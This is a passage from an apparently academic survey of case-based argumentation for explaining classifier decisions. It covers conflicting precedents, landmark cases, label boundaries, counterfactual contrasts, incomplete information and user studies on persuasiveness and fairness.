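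If explanations for different labels are compared by score, the comparison is unfair to the rarer label. In the real admission data, 39 of the 500 cases are refusals, so a refusal's absolute score can't exceed 0.078 and its harmonic score can't exceed about 0.14, even if no case contradicts it. An admission's harmonic score can reach 0.96. A sound refusal would therefore score lower than almost any widely supported admission. In many applications, the rare label, such as fraud or disease, is the one people most need explained.

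Morello and Ciabattoni's Bayesian model handles *S* better. It treats a precedent's reliability as an unknown probability that can be estimated more precisely as evidence comes in. Before it considers any other cases, it treats every value of that probability as equally likely. After *k* cases that agree with the precedent and *m* that contradict it, the average estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 2). Applied to the other nine applicants, this gives 0.8 for *A* (seven agree, one contradicts) and 0.2 for *B* (one agrees, seven contradict). *S* gets 0.5 with a very wide margin of error, because the data contain no test of it.

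Both approaches rely on counts of cases, so they can't tell an error from a justified exception. If *B*'s reference letter really was terrible, the refusal was correct, and *B* scores low only because the table is missing information.

### Newer and higher-ranking decisions

Courts also face conflicting precedents. Di Florio and colleagues formalise a rule from common law systems, by which a court follows the most recent decision of the highest court that binds it, rather than counting the precedents on each side. Before applying the rule, they set aside precedents that are overruled or *per incuriam*. A precedent is overruled if a court with the power to do so later decided a similar case the other way. It is *per incuriam* if the court that decided it ignored a binding precedent.

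Suppose a university's central board admitted *A* and later refused *B*, and a department bound by the board's decisions must now decide about *f*. The department follows the later decision and refuses *f*. If the board itself has to decide, the outcome depends on whether it was free to depart from its own earlier decisions when it refused *B*. If it was, *B* overruled *A*, and the board should refuse *f*. If it wasn't, the refusal of *B* was *per incuriam*, so the board may ignore it and should admit *f*.

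Each exception can also cancel the other. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, a decision that overrules a precedent loses this effect if it was itself *per incuriam*, and the older precedent becomes binding again. Likewise, a decision is not *per incuriam* if the precedent it ignored had already been overruled by another court.

Di Florio and colleagues prove that their rule gives a single answer whenever at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the relevant decisions count as simultaneous. They may treat decisions from the same week as simultaneous, because the second court is unlikely to have read the first court's reasons. Conflicts between simultaneous decisions can remain unresolved.

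Peters and colleagues suggest that future work on AF-CBA rank precedents by court. This would suit training data in which the labels come from people with different authority, for example if a senior doctor reviewed some of a junior doctor's diagnoses. Dates could help where standards change. If an admissions office had become stricter, *B* would be a better guide than *A*. But a recently picked mushroom is no better a precedent than one picked earlier, and many tables record neither the date of a label nor who assigned it.

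### Reasoning with the conflict left in

Another option is to keep the contradictory precedents and work out what still follows from them. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalises Horty's reason model to sets of precedents that may be inconsistent. As Peters and colleagues summarise it, a court must avoid creating new inconsistencies, whether or not the existing precedents are consistent. Depending on the precedents, the court may have to decide for one side or be free to decide for either.

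Training data lack the stated reasons that this model needs, so Morello and Ciabattoni adapt the approach to the result model, in two versions. The strict version gives a label only if at least one past case forces it and none forces the opposite. With *A*, *B* and *C*, it abstains on *f* and refuses *g*. The majority version picks the label that conflicts with the fewest precedents, which amounts to giving one vote to each past case that applies. It also abstains on *f*, because the vote is one to one, but it would admit *f* if there were a second admitted applicant like *A*. The strict version abstains more often as conflicts increase, which would be a serious drawback with data like the churn set.

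*An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (2024) deals with a related kind of conflict. Its derivation state argumentation framework, inspired by AA-CBR, models how a conclusion can change as more facts of a situation become known. The framework needs a hierarchy of norms, which a table of past applicants doesn't contain.

The strict version seems to give the most honest explanation for *f*, since the applicant would learn that the university's past decisions support both admission and refusal. It handles *g* less well. *B* is the only past case that applies to *g*, so both versions refuse *g*, even though most people no better than *B* may have been admitted. To defend admitting *g*, someone would have to find out from *B*'s file why the university refused *B*.

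## Where the boundary between the labels runs and what moves it

The university's decision about *B* affects *f* and *g* and also moves the line between admission and refusal. The fourth critical question is how close the focus case is to this line, and whether someone could reasonably move the line far enough to change the case's label.

No standard scheme for arguing from precedent seems to include a question about what moves the boundary between the labels. Bench-Capon and Atkinson come closest when they ask about a case that falls just short of a known threshold, but they take the past cases as given. Here, boundary adjustment means any change to the past cases, their labels, or the features and their order that changes which label the past cases force for some possible case. An adjustment counts as an objection only if there is a reason for it other than dislike of the output.

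### Regions and the gap between them

Each past case settles a region of possible cases. If test scores are whole numbers from 290 to 340, grade averages run from 7.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, and applicants either have research experience or don't, there are 3,162 possible applicants. With *B* set aside for now, *A* (310, 8.0, no research, admitted) forces admission for 1,302 of them, and *C* (300, 7.5, no research, refused) forces refusal for 66. The other 1,794, or 57%, fall in the gap, including *g*.

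The size of the gap is a poor guide to any one applicant's margin. *f* could lose eight points, four tenths of a grade and the research experience together, and *A* would still force admission. Someone with exactly 310 and 8.0 has no margin. AF-CBA defends both admissions by citing *A* and reporting no relevant differences, so a reader must also check the strengths to know how safe the label is.

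Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case base complete when it forces a label for every possible case. If it is also consistent, it gives each case exactly one label and could replace the classifier. Completeness alone is worth little, as the welfare data with four features show: they were complete because one refusal forced a refusal for everybody.

Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a case base using age and prior offences can never be complete when neither has an upper limit. There can always be someone a year older than the oldest person labelled "will reoffend", with one more prior offence than anyone labelled "won't reoffend". That person is too old for any precedent to force "will reoffend" and has too many prior offences for any to force "won't reoffend".

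The dataset that van Woerkom and colleagues labelled with a simple rule has a gap of this kind. The gap covers everyone aged 69 or over with exactly four prior offences, and everyone aged 76 or over with five or more. After they put all ages from 100 upwards into one category, adding a single precedent closed the gap. The precedent was a person in that category with four prior offences and the label "will reoffend". They could get that label from the rule, but a university with a gap in its past decisions has no such rule, so somebody would have to decide the case.

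### Landmark cases

Most past cases don't affect where the boundary runs. If the university had also admitted someone with 318 and 8.4, that admission would force no decision that *A* doesn't already force. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a landmark if no other case forces its label. They prove that whenever a case base forces a label, one of its landmarks does, so deleting a case that isn't a landmark doesn't move the boundary. In the mushroom data, 23 landmarks force every label that the full set of 8,124 cases forces.

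In consistent data, landmarks can show quite precisely where the line is. The rule-labelled dataset has six, and four of them sit right at the rule's thresholds:

| Age | Prior offences | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | will reoffend |
| 21 | 1 | won't reoffend |
| 23 | 2 | will reoffend |
| 24 | 3 | won't reoffend |

In inconsistent data, the landmarks tend to be the strangest cases. The COMPAS data with the real outcomes describe 5,873 people by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and prior offences. Only 88 people (1.5%) are landmarks, and for each of the other 5,785, at least one landmark forces the person's actual label. The two landmarks that force the labels of the most people are the man and the woman whose cases conflict with so many others.

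| | Won't reoffend | Will reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks with this label | 70 | 18 |
| Landmark with the widest reach | man of 23 with 11 prior offences | woman of 49 with none |
| People for whom it forces this label | 4,036 (69%) | 4,996 (85%) |

Van Woerkom and colleagues print 4,969 for the last total, but their columns add up to 4,996. The two reaches together exceed the number of people by 3,159, so these two cases alone force both labels on at least that many people. Because the two regions overlap, most of these people are not near a boundary between the labels in any useful sense.

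Landmarks are still a good place to start checking. An expert could read 88 files, though not 5,873, and an error in one of the 88 may affect thousands of explanations. This works less well for the churn data, where 6,009 of the 7,010 customers are landmarks when the directions come from logistic regression.

### What accepting an explanation commits a user to

Someone who accepts the defence of admitting *g* has moved the boundary. They have agreed that 322 points, an average of 7.8 and research experience are enough, and therefore that the university should admit everyone who is at least as strong on all three. Refusing *g* would move the boundary too, in the other direction. Counted over the same 3,162 possible applicants:

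| Past cases | Admission forced | Refusal forced | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *C* | 1,302 | 66 | 1,794 |
| *A*, *C* and *g* admitted | 1,340 | 66 | 1,756 |
| *A*, *C* and *g* refused | 1,302 | 594 | 1,266 |

Admitting *g* settles 38 more possible applicants, while refusing *g* settles 528 more, because *g* is a fairly strong candidate, with many possible applicants below and few above whom *A* didn't already cover. This difference doesn't show that admission is right, and real applicants are not spread evenly over the possible ones. But before accepting a refusal of *g*, the user could look at a few of the 528 and ask whether they would refuse those applicants too.

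AF-CBA does not add *g* to the case base when a user accepts the explanation. But if the case base is an archive of earlier classifications, *g* does become a precedent, and the order in which applicants arrive can matter. Suppose a slightly weaker applicant, *h*, has 320 points, an average of 7.7 and research experience. If the university refuses *g* first, it must then refuse *h*, but if it admits *h* first, it must then admit *g*. A classifier's early mistakes could therefore be used to justify later ones.

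### Repairs after a counterexample

Now bring back *B* (325, 8.5, research experience, refused), which contradicts *A*. Besides discarding one of the two cases, someone can add a feature that tells them apart or reorder the values of a feature they already have. Each of the following repairs makes the case base consistent:

| Repair | Forced for *f* | Forced for *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Discard *B* | admission | neither |
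| Discard *A* | refusal | refusal |
| Add reference letters (*B*'s was poor, everyone else's good) | admission | neither |
| Count research experience against applicants | refusal | refusal |

Consistency alone is not enough to choose between these repairs. The last one removes the contradiction because *B* has research experience and *A* doesn't, so the decision on *A* no longer constrains the decision on *B*. But that is its only merit, and hardly anyone would believe it. The repair based on the reference letters is better if someone checks the files and finds that *B*'s letter was poor.

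Each added feature is one more condition that a new case must meet before a precedent forces its label. Adding features can therefore only shrink the regions where precedents force a label and remove conflicts, or leave both unchanged. Even a column of random numbers would probably raise the consistency of the churn data, so a rise in consistency is no evidence that the new feature was related to the decisions.

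*A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses the COMPAS program's own outputs as labels instead of what people later did. The program's risk scores were highly inconsistent, but the supervision levels it recommended were highly consistent. The paper attributes the inconsistency in the risk scores to important features that the program used but the dataset lacks. That may well be right, but confirming it would require obtaining those features and checking that they account for the conflicts in particular.

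Reordering has a similar drawback, because ranking fewer of a feature's values reduces conflicts but widens the gap. Van Woerkom and colleagues say that if a feature's values aren't ranked at all, every case becomes a landmark. This is slightly overstated, since two mushrooms from the same woods could still be compared.

### Cut-offs behind the labels

Even a case base without conflicts may have a boundary that somebody chose for convenience. The admission data give each applicant an estimated chance of admission, not a decision, and Prakken and Ratsma labelled values below 0.5 as refusals and the rest as admissions. An applicant with a chance of 0.49 thus becomes a precedent for refusal, just like one with a chance of 0.1, although no university refused either.

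If *A*'s chance had been 0.52, a cut-off of 0.55 would turn *A* into a refusal, and nothing would force admission for *f* any more. Raising the cut-off can turn admissions into refusals but not the reverse, so the region of forced admissions can shrink but not grow. Someone defending an admission can therefore test it by raising the cut-off a little and checking whether the precedent is still an admission. This test needs the original numbers, which a table of yes-or-no labels omits.

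Cut-offs also make it hard to judge how serious a conflict is. One of Prakken and Ratsma's example explanations reports that past cases force both "admitted" and "declined" for a student. The declined precedent is better than the admitted one on all six numerical features (the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

| | Admitted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| GRE (general exam) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| TOEFL (English exam) | 0.00 | 0.32 |
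| University rating | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Statement of purpose | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Letters of recommendation | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Grade average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If the two rows' estimated chances were 0.51 and 0.49, the conflict is a small irregularity that straddles the cut-off, but if they were 0.8 and 0.2, something is badly wrong with one of the rows. If the estimated chance never fell when a feature improved, the labels would be consistent at any cut-off, so the cut-off did not create the conflict. But it determines which irregularities show up as conflicts and makes them all look equally large.

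In the mushroom data, doubtful specimens are labelled "poisonous", which is sensible for anyone deciding what to eat. But it means a precedent with that label supports only the conclusion that the new mushroom isn't known to be safe. A toxicologist might want to draw the line elsewhere but couldn't, because the label doesn't separate the doubtful specimens from the deadly ones.

Van Woerkom and colleagues found errors in how the COMPAS dataset converts raw risk scores into scores from 1 to 10. Defining "high risk" by a cut-off on the converted scores may therefore put some people on the wrong side of it and make their cases faulty precedents.

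### Contrasting cases near the line

When past cases leave a gap, lawyers often explore it with invented cases. HYPO took its name from Rissland's work on such hypotheticals. Bench-Capon describes the idea this way: if a dispute falls between precedents with different outcomes, lawyers can vary its position on a dimension, or add or remove a dimension, until intuition suggests where the line should go. He adds that the finished program used this less than one might have hoped.

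Bench-Capon's own example is the rule on searching cars in the United States. The police normally need a warrant, but they may search a car without one if there is probable cause and the matter is urgent enough. Bench-Capon places cases on a diagram with two dimensions, urgency and the expectation of privacy. When only one of them is extreme, it usually decides the case. When neither is extreme, the two have to be traded off, and the boundary is a diagonal line if the trade-off is even and a curve otherwise. When both are extreme, as in an intimate search during an emergency, precedents from the rest of the diagram don't determine what should happen, so a court has to decide which value matters more.

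The same technique works on *g*. The user can keep the 322 points and the research experience fixed, lower the average step by step, and ask an admissions officer when they would stop admitting, then run the same series through the classifier. If the officer stops at 7.9 and the classifier at 7.5, then *g*, at 7.8, falls between their cutoffs, and the disagreement is about the standard itself.

Real cases can also provide the contrast. One would be the near neighbour of *f* from the earlier comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers, who was refused with 318 points, an average of 7.9 and research experience. *A* forces admission for anyone with 318 points, research experience and an average of 8.0. For applicants with that score and experience, the line must therefore run between 7.9 and 8.0, which closes the gap there.

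Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, studied how often such contrasts exist. Their running example is an app that tells a man he is over the alcohol limit for driving. He weighs 80 kg and has had six units in one hour on an empty stomach. A good contrasting case is a man who was under the limit and differs only in having drunk the six units over an hour and a half. A bad one is a woman who was also under the limit but had 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal. She differs from the driver in four ways, so he can't tell which of them put her under the limit.

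Keane and Smyth call a contrasting case good if it differs on at most two features, a limit they base on evidence about how people learn categories, not on tests of explanations. They then compared all pairs of cases with different labels in 20 well-known datasets. In nearly every dataset, under 1% of the pairs were good, and most pairs differed on five features or more. These figures understate how often a case has a good contrast, because the comparison treated 80 kg and 80.1 kg as different and because a person needs only one good contrast. When Keane and Smyth ignored differences of 1–2% and counted cases instead of pairs, still only about 11% of cases in five datasets had a good contrast.

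Their remedy is to build contrasts from the good pairs that do exist:

1. Find the good pair in which one case most resembles the new one.
2. Copy the new case, but replace the one or two features on which the pair differs with the values from the pair's other case.
3. Ask the classifier for the label of the result. If the label has changed, the contrast is ready.
4. If it hasn't, try the values of other past cases with the desired label, starting with the closest.

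For a driver of 85 kg, the method might take the hour and a half from the pair above and check whether that brings him under the limit. Steps 1 to 3 raised the share of cases with a good contrast from 11% to just over 40%, and step 4 raised it to just under 94%. Without step 4, the built contrasts were on average about 20% further from the new case than natural ones, and with it they were about 10% further. Keane and Smyth did not test whether users find the built contrasts helpful.

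Only the natural contrasts (11%) can serve as counterexamples in an argument from precedent. A built contrast is a hypothetical case labelled by the classifier, so it helps show where the classifier's boundary runs. Citing it as a past case would mean using one of the classifier's outputs to justify another.

### When feature values are missing

When an applicant's file is incomplete, it may not be clear on which side of the line the case falls. Odekerken (2023) describes an application in which some values were completely unknown and others had several possibilities. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) therefore gives each feature a set of possible values. A focus case is stable if the past cases give the same result for every choice of those values. If it isn't stable, the next task is to find the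 relevant values, which are the ones someone would have to rule out to make the case stable.

Take three applicants with gaps in their files, and use only *A* and *C* as past cases:

| Test score | Grade average | Research experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | 8.4 | unknown | stable, admission forced |
| 322 | 7.8 | unknown | stable, neither label forced |
| 322 | 7.8 to 8.1 | yes | not stable |

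For the applicant in the first row, there is no need to ask about research, because *A* had none. Asking about research won't help with the second applicant either, whose result is stable only in the sense that more information about research would leave the case in the gap. In the third row, *A* forces admission if the average is 8.0 or 8.1, and nothing is forced if it is 7.8 or 7.9. The useful question is therefore about grades, and an answer of "at least 8.0" would settle the case.

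Checking every combination of values would quickly become impractical, since ten features with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations. Odekerken and colleagues provide efficient algorithms. When all values are ranked, a shortcut should exist, because a consistent case base that forces admission for the weakest version of an applicant also forces it for every stronger version.

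A later journal article, *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, allows gaps in the precedents as well. It also adds a test of possibility, which checks whether a user can give an unstable case a particular label without making the case base inconsistent. If the label has to hold for all the values the file leaves open, the university could admit the applicant in the third row straight away. It could not refuse them, because the refusal would contradict *A* if the average turned out to be 8.0.

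The same reading of labels is riskier for old files. Suppose the university admitted someone with 310 points, and the file gives their average only as "7.5 to 8.5". If the admission holds for every value in that range, it forces admission for anyone with the same score, an average of 7.5 and at least as much research experience. That is right if the admissions office didn't care about the exact average. But if the office knew the average was 8.5 and the record was later lost, the case base now has a far lower standard than the university ever applied.

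Another approach handles missing information within the model of precedent itself. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) presents four models that accept incomplete cases. They differ in whether features have ordered values and whether a hierarchy connects them. The running example comes from prison law. In all four models, new precedents never undo a forced label, as in the original model, and neither do new facts about the case.

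The original model with factors doesn't guarantee that its conclusions will hold when new facts are added, because it treats an unrecorded factor as absent. In a trade secrets dispute that matches the deception case on every recorded factor, it would force a win for the plaintiff, then withdraw that result if someone recorded that competitors could reverse-engineer the product. A model that keeps its conclusions as facts are added has to wait until the record shows whether they could, so it will leave more cases in the gap where neither outcome is forced.

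## What tests show about the explanations

Most of the explanations so far have been single examples, many of them invented. Prakken and Ratsma also generated explanations in bulk. They took every case in their three datasets in turn as the focus case, gave the program its actual label to defend, and let it choose a precedent from all the other cases. They did this with the full datasets and again with random samples of 500 mushrooms and 500 customers. (The admission data have only 500 cases anyway.)

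A defence is called trivial if the precedent has no relevant differences from the focus case, so the defender has nothing to explain away.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best precedents per case, full data | 82.4 | 76.7 | 105.9 |
| The same, non-trivial explanations only | 9.1 | 18.9 | 6.2 |
| Trivial explanations, full data | 99.83% | 91.52% | 92.00% |
| Trivial explanations, 500 cases | 77.00% | 62.20% | 92.00% |

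The large numbers of best precedents come mostly from the trivial explanations, where it hardly matters which precedent the program cites. For the other explanations, where the choice does matter, the program still has to pick one of about 6 to 19 precedents on average.

Trivial explanations become more common as the case base grows, because a larger case base is more likely to contain a case with the same label that is no stronger on any feature. Only about 14 of the 8,124 mushrooms needed a nontrivial explanation. Prakken and Ratsma consider this a drawback because their model then rarely uses the part that deals with differences between cases.

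The churn figure also depends on how the program sets each feature's direction. Van Woerkom and colleagues' counts suggest that most churn explanations would stop being trivial if the program used logistic regression instead of correlation. Claims of compensation may therefore matter much more for these customers than the first experiments indicated.

### What a trivial explanation is worth

A trivial explanation should be the best kind for a reader because it assumes nothing about how much weight each feature has. But it is of little use if the program could have generated an explanation for the opposite label just as easily.

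Prakken and Ratsma point out that the share of cases with a trivial explanation for the opposite label equals the share of inconsistent cases, which is about 1% of the mushrooms, 20% of the applicants and 52% of the customers. Since 91.5% of the customers have a trivial explanation for their actual label and 51.6% have one for the opposite label, at least 43% must have both. For each of these customers, the program could cite a precedent without relevant differences to support "stay", or another to support "leave".

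In practice, the program defends a classifier's output, which may be wrong. Prakken and Ratsma therefore trained classifiers on four fifths of the data, collected their outputs for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every case had an output. They used a random forest for the applicants and a logistic regression for the customers. They left out the mushrooms, because several classifiers made no mistakes on them. The table shows how often the explanation was trivial, depending on which label the program had to defend:

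| Label to defend | Admission | Churn, 500 cases | Churn, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual label, all cases | 92.00% | 62.20% | 91.52% |
| Opposite label, all cases | 20.20% | 15.80% | 51.62% |
| Classifier's output, where correct | 95.09% | 75.55% | 96.88% |
| Classifier's output, where wrong | 68.75% | 59.34% | 93.51% |

The second and fourth rows both concern wrong labels, but the percentages in the fourth are far higher. A classifier tends to mislabel people who resemble those with the other label, rather than people at random, and the case base is most likely to contain a precedent for the wrong label for these same people. Because the classifier and the explanation both draw on the same past cases, an unusual case can lead to both a wrong label and a precedent that supports it.

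To find out what a user could infer from a trivial explanation, we need the number of errors. Prakken and Ratsma don't give it, but we can calculate it from the percentages for the smaller datasets. In the admission data, 22 of 32 is 68.75% and 445 of 468 is 95.09%, and no other plausible number of errors fits both figures. The same method gives 91 errors for the sample of 500 customers. For the full churn data, I assume 20% of the outputs were wrong, consistent with the classifier's F1 score of 0.797.

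| | Wrong, all outputs | Wrong, trivial explanation | Wrong, non-trivial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 32 of 500 (6%) | 22 of 467 (5%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Churn, 500 cases | 91 of 500 (18%) | 54 of 363 (15%) | 37 of 137 (27%) |
| Churn, full data | 20% | 19% | 34% |

A trivial explanation should therefore hardly change a user's confidence. An applicant's chance of having received a wrong output falls from about 6% to 5%, and a customer's (in the full data) from 20% to 19%. A non-trivial explanation is more useful because it should make the user noticeably more suspicious, but it is rare, and most outputs that come with one are still correct.

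The admission counts are small, and the random forest's F1 score of 0.964 suggests that it made fewer than 32 errors in at least one run. Fewer errors would lower all three admission percentages, but the contrast between the two kinds of explanation would remain.

### When the defender has nothing to point to

Prakken and Ratsma also counted how often the defender had to use an empty compensation, which dismisses the differences without naming a strength. They used 500 cases from each dataset because the full datasets produced so few non-trivial explanations.

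| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial explanation | 385 | 311 | 460 |
| No best precedent needs empty compensation | 54 | 174 | 39 |
| Some best precedents need it | 60 | 15 | 1 |
| All best precedents need it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There was only one case in which every best precedent needed an empty compensation. The table lists it under the mushroom data, but Prakken and Ratsma's text describes it as a customer. The table is probably right, since each of its columns adds up to 500 and moving the case would change two of those totals.

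Prakken and Ratsma find the low numbers encouraging. I am more cautious, because in the experiments any strength could compensate for any weakness. A defence in the second row needs only one feature on which the focus case is better, however unimportant that feature is.

In the mushroom column, whether a reader saw a reason or a bare assertion could also depend on how the program broke ties among the best precedents. The 115 mushrooms with a non-trivial explanation had about 40 best precedents each. For 60 of these mushrooms, some best precedents left the defender with a strength to name and others didn't.

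### Reading one of the explanations

Prakken and Ratsma print one explanation for each dataset. In the explanation for the fishy-smelling mushroom, the past cases force "poisonous" because the mushroom has no relevant differences from the poisonous precedent and has relevant differences from every edible mushroom in the database.

The evidence is a table that compares the two mushrooms on cap shape, gill spacing, ring type and other features. It has 21 rows, one for each feature in the dataset except veil type, which Prakken and Ratsma removed because it is the same for every mushroom. Only four rows show a difference, and the reader has to find them. The table also can't support the second reason, because it doesn't include any edible mushrooms.

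A mushroom picker would probably prefer a much shorter list. Prakken and Ratsma agree that the number of features needs to be reduced, and mention earlier work that used a neural network to select features. But removing a feature can create conflicts between past cases. Hiding matching rows from the reader while keeping them in the comparison would avoid this, although it wouldn't help when two cases differ on most features.

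Peters and colleagues instead measured the size of the whole argument, using the version of the game that serves as a classifier. No winning strategy went beyond a citation, an objection and a reply. The number of branches varied, because the defender needs an answer to every counterexample the opponent could cite. Strategies averaged between 1 and 6 branches for the admission, churn and terrorism data, but more than 70 for COMPAS, where one strategy had 1,093.

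Peters and colleagues compare this with decision trees, which had between 38 and 1,993 end points, and conclude that the arguments are simpler. This comparison seems too favourable to the arguments. To understand one output of a decision tree, a reader only has to follow one path, which for COMPAS averaged about 15 steps. A winning strategy has to be read in full, and a single objection in it may list a dozen features. Peters and colleagues themselves describe these measures as proxies for what people can understand.

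### Whether past cases convince people

None of these experiments involved users. In August 2026, Peters and colleagues still called for a systematic study of when users can understand such explanations. For now, the best evidence comes from studies of simpler explanations, which show a past case without an argument about how it differs from the new one.

The study usually cited in favour of past cases is by Cunningham and colleagues (2003). As Gates, Leake and Wilkerson describe it in *Cases are King*, participants saw predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule, or no explanation, and participants rated how convincing it was. They found past cases clearly more convincing than rules.

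Gates and colleagues used the same task to find out how best to present a case. They recruited 110 people and analysed the 89 who completed all twelve trials. In each trial, the participant entered the details of a pub visit, received a prediction, and saw one of four explanations:

- the most similar past case;
- that case with a table of similarities and differences;
- that case with the same comparison in words;
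- that case together with the most similar case that had the opposite label.

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether it would lead them to trust future decisions. All four versions did fairly well, with averages between about 3.4 and 4.2. The fourth did worst, scoring about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the version with the table on all three ratings. The other three did not differ significantly.

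Prakken and Ratsma suggest that AF-CBA's trivial explanations would be more informative if the program also showed some cases with the opposite label, but this study suggests that people would like the explanations less with those cases included.

But people may be right to trust a system less after seeing a counterexample. Gates and colleagues chose the twelve trials so that about half of the predictions were wrong, and didn't tell participants which ones. A good explanation of a wrong prediction should get a low convincingness rating. The fourth version still scored lower when Gates and colleagues controlled for errors, but they don't report whether it helped people tell wrong predictions from right ones, which is the purpose of a critical question about counterexamples.

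The participants were also unusual in that 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Most people already have some idea of how alcohol affects drivers, and Gates and colleagues think experts in a harder domain might make more use of a counterexample.

An earlier study by Doyle and colleagues (2006), which Gates and colleagues also summarise, comes closer to an a fortiori argument. Its system could show either the nearest case or one closer to the boundary between the two decisions, much as a weaker applicant who got in makes a better precedent than an equally strong one. Participants preferred the cases closer to the boundary for decisions about admitting or discharging patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for two other tasks, one of which was the pub task. Doyle and colleagues suspect that complexity explains the difference, because a case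 near the boundary helps more when it is less obvious which decision each feature supports. Counterexamples had little effect overall, but participants found them useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

### Whether past cases seem fair

People may find a precedent convincing when it concerns a stranger in a pub but resent one that decides their own loan. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, collects evidence of this kind and argues that designers should generally avoid explaining by cases.

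Binns and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation for automated decisions. In the case-based style, a driver might read that the decision was based on thousands of similar cases, such as that of Claire, who was 38, drove 850 miles a month, sometimes exceeded the speed limit, and had an accident the following year. Participants rated this style lower on appropriateness and fairness of the process, most consistently against explanations of what would have changed the decision. The effect appeared mainly when the same people saw several styles.

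Dodge and colleagues found the same in 2019 with explanations that a program generated from a real model of reoffending. Each explanation gave the number of people in the training data with the same features as the defendant and the share who had reoffended. One participant thought it unfair to judge a defendant by only 22 other people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, the explanation contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of the people with the same features had the predicted label.

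AF-CBA would avoid that problem because it cites a single precedent, which always has the predicted label, and leaves out the count. But a defendant who reads about one similar person who reoffended can't know that most such people didn't. AF-CBA might therefore score better for fairness while giving people less information.

Prakken and Ratsma interpret low fairness ratings more favorably, suggesting that people may see more injustice in a case-based explanation because they understand it better. The participant who objected to the 22 people seems to be an example, because that person understood the explanation and found the evidence too weak. We can't tell from a fairness rating alone whether an explanation treats people badly or helps them see that the decision does.

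Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) report the most worrying result in Dodge's collection. Examples and rules both persuaded people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved people's performance compared with no explanation. If this carries over to AF-CBA, its trivial explanations, which cite a precedent with no relevant differences, are a particular risk because users would find them hard to resist. More than two thirds of the random forest's wrong outputs about applicants came with such an explanation.

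AF-CBA also lists the weaknesses of its own precedent, which these examples did not. The nearest evidence on whether this helps comes from physicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) report in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* that seeing both sides did little to improve the physicians' accuracy. The physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions, but without better accuracy, the added confidence is not clearly an improvement.

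### Questions instead of answers

A system can also put the critical questions to the user. Fischer and colleagues hope that questions will make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's recommendation. They cite an experiment in which Danry and colleagues (2023) turned explanations such as "the patient has the flu because of a headache" into questions, roughly "if a patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" People became better at judging whether the reasoning was valid.

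Their taxonomy sorts such questions into ten types, adapted from Socratic questioning in education and from a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues' *Questions* (2025), an earlier version of the taxonomy, includes two sample questions that would suit an explanation by precedent well. The first, whether earlier patients with a similar profile received a different treatment, is a request for counterexamples. The second, whether the physician would suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older, tests how close the case is to the boundary.

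Other types go beyond the argument from precedent to the patient's preferences, the consequences of the treatment, and the physician's assumptions. A defensible label settles only part of the physician's decision about what to do.

The taxonomy has had little testing. Fischer and colleagues discussed it with two medical and three educational researchers and left the effect of the questions to future work. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (2026) describes a prototype they built later. The prototype imitates a system that spine clinics use to choose a treatment for chronic low back pain, and adds five questions to the system's predictions. For a 47-year-old patient, for example, it asks whether age is relevant, since the patient is close to a threshold at 50. It also asks whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to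 "yes", because the predicted success of surgery would then rise from 23% to 46%.

Six spine specialists tried it and generally thought the questions wouldn't help them much to reflect on their decisions. Some questions were about things they always check, such as earlier operations, and others were about things they considered less important, such as age. They thought the questions could be somewhat useful as reminders at the end of a long day and for teaching beginners how the system works. A beginner might not know, to take one of their examples, that a clinician may consider an earlier operation negligible if it took place 20 years ago, even though it can strongly affect the system's prediction.

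The six interviews suggest that a fixed list of critical questions would soon bore an expert, and that a program should ask only about points the expert is likely to overlook. They can't establish whether the questions improve decisions. A larger test may take a while, because in *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (2026) Fischer was still looking for a suitable decision task for a planned study.

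The evidence for a different kind of aid is slightly more direct. In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) tested a tool that assesses a user's reasoning for qualities such as clarity, fairness and logic. It also finds evidence on each claim and marks it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. Thirteen people used both this tool and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and gave better rationales for their decisions with the tool. This is encouraging, though people who give better rationales may not make better decisions.

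### Automating the questions

The five questions in the spine prototype were written in advance, so Fischer and colleagues also tried generating questions with a language model. They used LIME to find the features that count for and against a prediction, then prompted the language model to write a short question about them. One of the generated questions was why the clinician would prioritise conservative care despite concerns about recovery expectation, prior surgery and neuromuscular conditions.

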